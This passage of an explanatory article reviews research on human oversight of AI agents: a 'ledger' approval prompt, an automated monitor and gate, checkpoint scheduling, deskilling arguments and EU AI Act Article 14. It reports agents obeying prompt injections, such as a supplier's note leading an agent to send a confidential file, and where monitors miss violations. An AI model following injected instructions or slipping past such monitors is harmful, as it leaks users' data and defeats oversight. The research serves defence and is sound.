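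The rate of unsafe approvals was 30.8 percentage points lower with the ledger than with the conventional prompt. Adding information accounts for 22.5 of those points, and organising it for the other 8.3. A company could therefore get most of the benefit from an ordinary log with the user's restriction at the top, provided its reviewers read the log as carefully as the volunteers did.

The evidence that the ledger works better than the log is weak. Participants approved 29 of 120 unsafe requests with the ledger and 39 with the log. After the researchers adjusted for differences such as task length, the gap was 7.9 percentage points in the ledger's favour, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse, which includes zero. Two careless people in the log group could have produced a gap of ten decisions if each had approved all six of their unsafe requests.

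There is slightly better evidence that the ledger saves time compared with the log. Decisions took about five seconds less with the ledger, but the interval for this difference only just excluded zero. Participants also answered more questions about the requests correctly with the ledger (81.7% compared with 76.7%), though this could be chance. They found both prompts much more demanding than the conventional one, rating their workload at 43 or 44 out of 100 compared with 27.

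Approvals of legitimate requests fell much less than approvals of unsafe ones, from 91.7% to 85.8%, but the drop matters because most requests in real work are legitimate. Suppose ten requests in 1,000 are unsafe. At the study's rates, reviewers using the ledger would stop about three more unsafe requests than reviewers using a conventional prompt. They would also refuse about 58 more legitimate requests and spend nearly five more hours reviewing. The extra refusals and time may be justified for requests to send files outside the company, but hardly for requests to move a meeting. The rates might also change, because reviewers who rarely see an unsafe request may stop reading the evidence.

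The ledger did not help participants catch violations that depended on a chain of several steps. They approved seven of 30 with the ledger and seven of 30 with the log. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one statement may be too compressed for these cases and that a small diagram of the files might work better.

The study also assumed that every statement on the screen was correct. A confident but wrong statement could cause the automation bias that the ledger is supposed to reduce, and the researchers say a future study should test this. They cite *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), in which an interface helped people find errors in an agent's record faster but also increased their false confidence.

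### How much the monitor catches

In a separate test without human reviewers, Hossain and colleagues gave the monitor 120 unsafe actions and 120 harmless ones. It flagged 107 of the unsafe actions (89.2%), missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. Among the harmless actions, it raised five false alerts and returned "unknown" twice. The unsafe actions were five scripted variants of each of 24 attacks, so they provide less evidence than 120 different attacks would.

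In another test, two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, carried out whole tasks while a gate blocked every action that the monitor classified as a violation or as unknown.

| Agent's model | Attacked runs with an unauthorised effect, without the gate | With the gate | Ordinary tasks completed, without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52 of 120 | 6 of 120 | 104 of 120 | 100 of 120 |
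| Qwen3-8B | 58 of 120 | 7 of 120 | 110 of 120 | 106 of 120 |

Current commercial models would probably follow fewer of these injections to begin with, so a company using one should expect a smaller reduction. The monitor's results are more likely to hold for these models, because it checks recorded actions without calling a language model.

The researchers also tested the monitor with parts removed. The full version caught 69 of 80 cumulative violations. Without its running record of the task, it caught 16. This supports their claim that checking one action at a time is not enough, whether software or a person does the checking. Without the user's own restriction, the monitor caught 30 and raised three times as many false alerts, so general warnings about sensitive actions work much less well than checking actions against what the user forbade.

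When the researchers hid part of the agent's activity, the monitor caught 51 of the 80 violations. The gate still stopped most unsafe effects, but it blocked so many unknowns that the agent completed only 76.7% of its ordinary tasks. Many real products would have similar gaps in their records, because agents often use outside services that a company can't fully track.

The gate would have stopped 113 of the 120 unsafe actions in the first test, counting the unknowns. Participants with the ledger refused 91 of 120 in theirs. The two tests used different requests, so the comparison is rough, but it gives a reason to question whether a person should review the clear cases. Hossain and colleagues suggest letting the gate handle what it can decide and sending the unknowns to a person, with the missing evidence marked. In the first test, a person would have been asked about eight requests instead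 of 240. The seven missed violations would have gone through unseen, so this arrangement makes sense only where the monitor's record is nearly complete.

### Plans, checkpoints and interruptions

The ledger improves a prompt that appears at a fixed moment, but people can also supervise an agent at other times. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found four kinds of oversight work: setting limits before the agent started, planning the task with it, watching it run and reviewing the result.

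In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents on live websites under four strategies. The strategies differed in how users divided the work with the agent and how closely they followed it. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but users of those strategies were not correspondingly better at stopping the problematic actions that did occur. Whether people intervened depended partly on whether they recognized that a decision was needed.

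This suggests that reviewing a plan and reviewing an action serve different purposes. If the user in the invoice example had reviewed a plan, it might have read "add up the invoices, write a report, send it to the auditor", which is what she wanted. The agent would read the supplier's note only after she had approved the plan. The ledger is designed for that later stage, when the request to approve an action looks routine and the user needs a reason to stop and think.

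Zhou and colleagues worked out how often an agent should ask for confirmation. Seven of the eight people they watched disliked checking only at the end, because one early mistake could ruin everything after it. People who found a mistake generally went back to the beginning, searched for the first wrong step, explained the correction and waited for the agent to redo the rest. Checking every step would avoid this, but the agent would then save them little work.

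The researchers turned this pattern into a calculation. In a simplified version, suppose the agent takes *n* steps between checks and gets each one right with probability *p*. The chance that all of them are right is *p*^*n*, and the chance that the first error occurs at step *m* is *p*^(*m*−1) × (1 − *p*). The expected time spent on the check and on repairing any error it reveals is

*C* + Σ *p*^(*m*−1) (1 − *p*) [*mD* + *F* + (*n* − *m* + 1)*R*]

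where the sum runs from *m* = 1 to *n*. *C* is the time needed for the check, *D* the time to inspect one step while searching for the error, *F* the time to explain the correction, and *R* the time the agent needs to redo one step. The full model also includes the expected time for the rest of the task, and works backwards from the last step to find the schedule with the lowest total.

One of the test tasks was an eight-step shopping trip in which each step had an 87.5% chance of being right. The chance of getting all eight steps right is 34%. If the agent makes its first mistake at step two and the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo seven steps at 20 seconds each, which takes 140 seconds. A check after step four would reduce that to three steps and 60 seconds.

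In a simulated environment, 48 participants tried both approaches on shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Checks at the calculated points reduced the average time per task by 13.5%, from 265 seconds to 229, and 81% of participants preferred them. The time savings came almost entirely from early errors. Checks reduced task time by about 29% when the error came early and by 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when it came late.

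These results concern ordinary mistakes, and the model measures only time. By that measure, an agent that rarely makes mistakes needs few checks. But even a highly reliable agent can encounter a trap, and an attacker won't strike at random. Redoing a step also can't unsend an email. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

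*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists the obvious candidates: payments, deletions, password handling, permission changes and messages to outsiders. It recommends that developers assign each kind of action an explicit form of oversight, which can differ from one kind to another. Such a rule would have prompted the user before the agent sent report.csv, but she would still have needed something like the ledger to know why she should refuse.

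### The argument that agents push people out of the loop

Even a better approval prompt depends on a capable reviewer. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that using agents gradually weakens the abilities needed to supervise them. The user has to judge the agent's steps while doing her own work, and the steps arrive faster than she can read them, so she approves most of them by habit. She also gets less practice at the work the agent does and becomes worse at recognising when something is wrong. Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983, because the person is least prepared to take over just when the machine fails.

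Mitchell and colleagues add that careless approvals could also make the models worse. Developers often train models on human feedback, so these approvals could teach a model that poor work is acceptable.

The argument is plausible, but the evidence for its long-term part is indirect. That evidence comes from older forms of automation and from studies of people who use AI for other work, such as writing essays. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper with no experiment of its own. The worst results so far can also be explained without lost skill. Anthropic's testers blocked only 13.6% of dangerous commands in single sessions too short for anyone's expertise to fade.

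If the argument is right, the ledger could make the problem worse. A bookkeeper who relies on its statements for a year may forget how to trace a file through a log, and would then be less able to notice a false statement. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that developers add pauses at important points, and that employers rotate reviewers, train them to recognise fatigue and make sure they keep practising the underlying work.

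Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, reach a similar conclusion from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. They argue that a supervisor must know enough about what the system can do, see enough of its actions, have meaningful control over it and be able to intervene in time. The user with the conventional prompt had control, because she could refuse, and she still had time. But she could not see where the file came from, and more effort would not have helped. This supports their claim that the companies that build and deploy agents share responsibility for oversight.

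### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers human oversight of high-risk systems, will place part of that responsibility on companies. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it.

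The person overseeing the system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, watch for unexpected behaviour and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and stop the system safely. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

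Article 14 mentions automation bias by name and requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it. This is a modest requirement, and a provider might try to meet it with a notice like the disclaimer that most people overlooked in the "Are You Sure?" study. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. They also expect the awareness requirement to be hard to enforce.

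The more useful part of Article 14 may be its general demand for effective oversight, because a regulator can test whether oversight is effective. The regulator could ask a provider how many unsafe requests reviewers approve when they use the product's own approval prompt, and how many legitimate ones they refuse. Given the ledger study's figures, a prompt that gives only a short description would be hard to defend.

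None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set new starting dates for the rules on high-risk systems. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include screening job applicants. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

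Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard in October 2026 and were still developing the rest.

Many agents will fall outside Article 14 even then. The law firm Arthur Cox, summarising the Commission's draft guidelines, explains that a system's intended purpose determines whether it is high-risk. An agent sold to rank job candidates would probably count as high-risk, but the invoice agent probably would not, even though both can leak confidential files.

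For agents that do qualify, *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) advises providers to start by listing all of the agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems. It concludes that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. The ledger needs much the same information, because its monitor can follow invoice rows only through systems it can observe.
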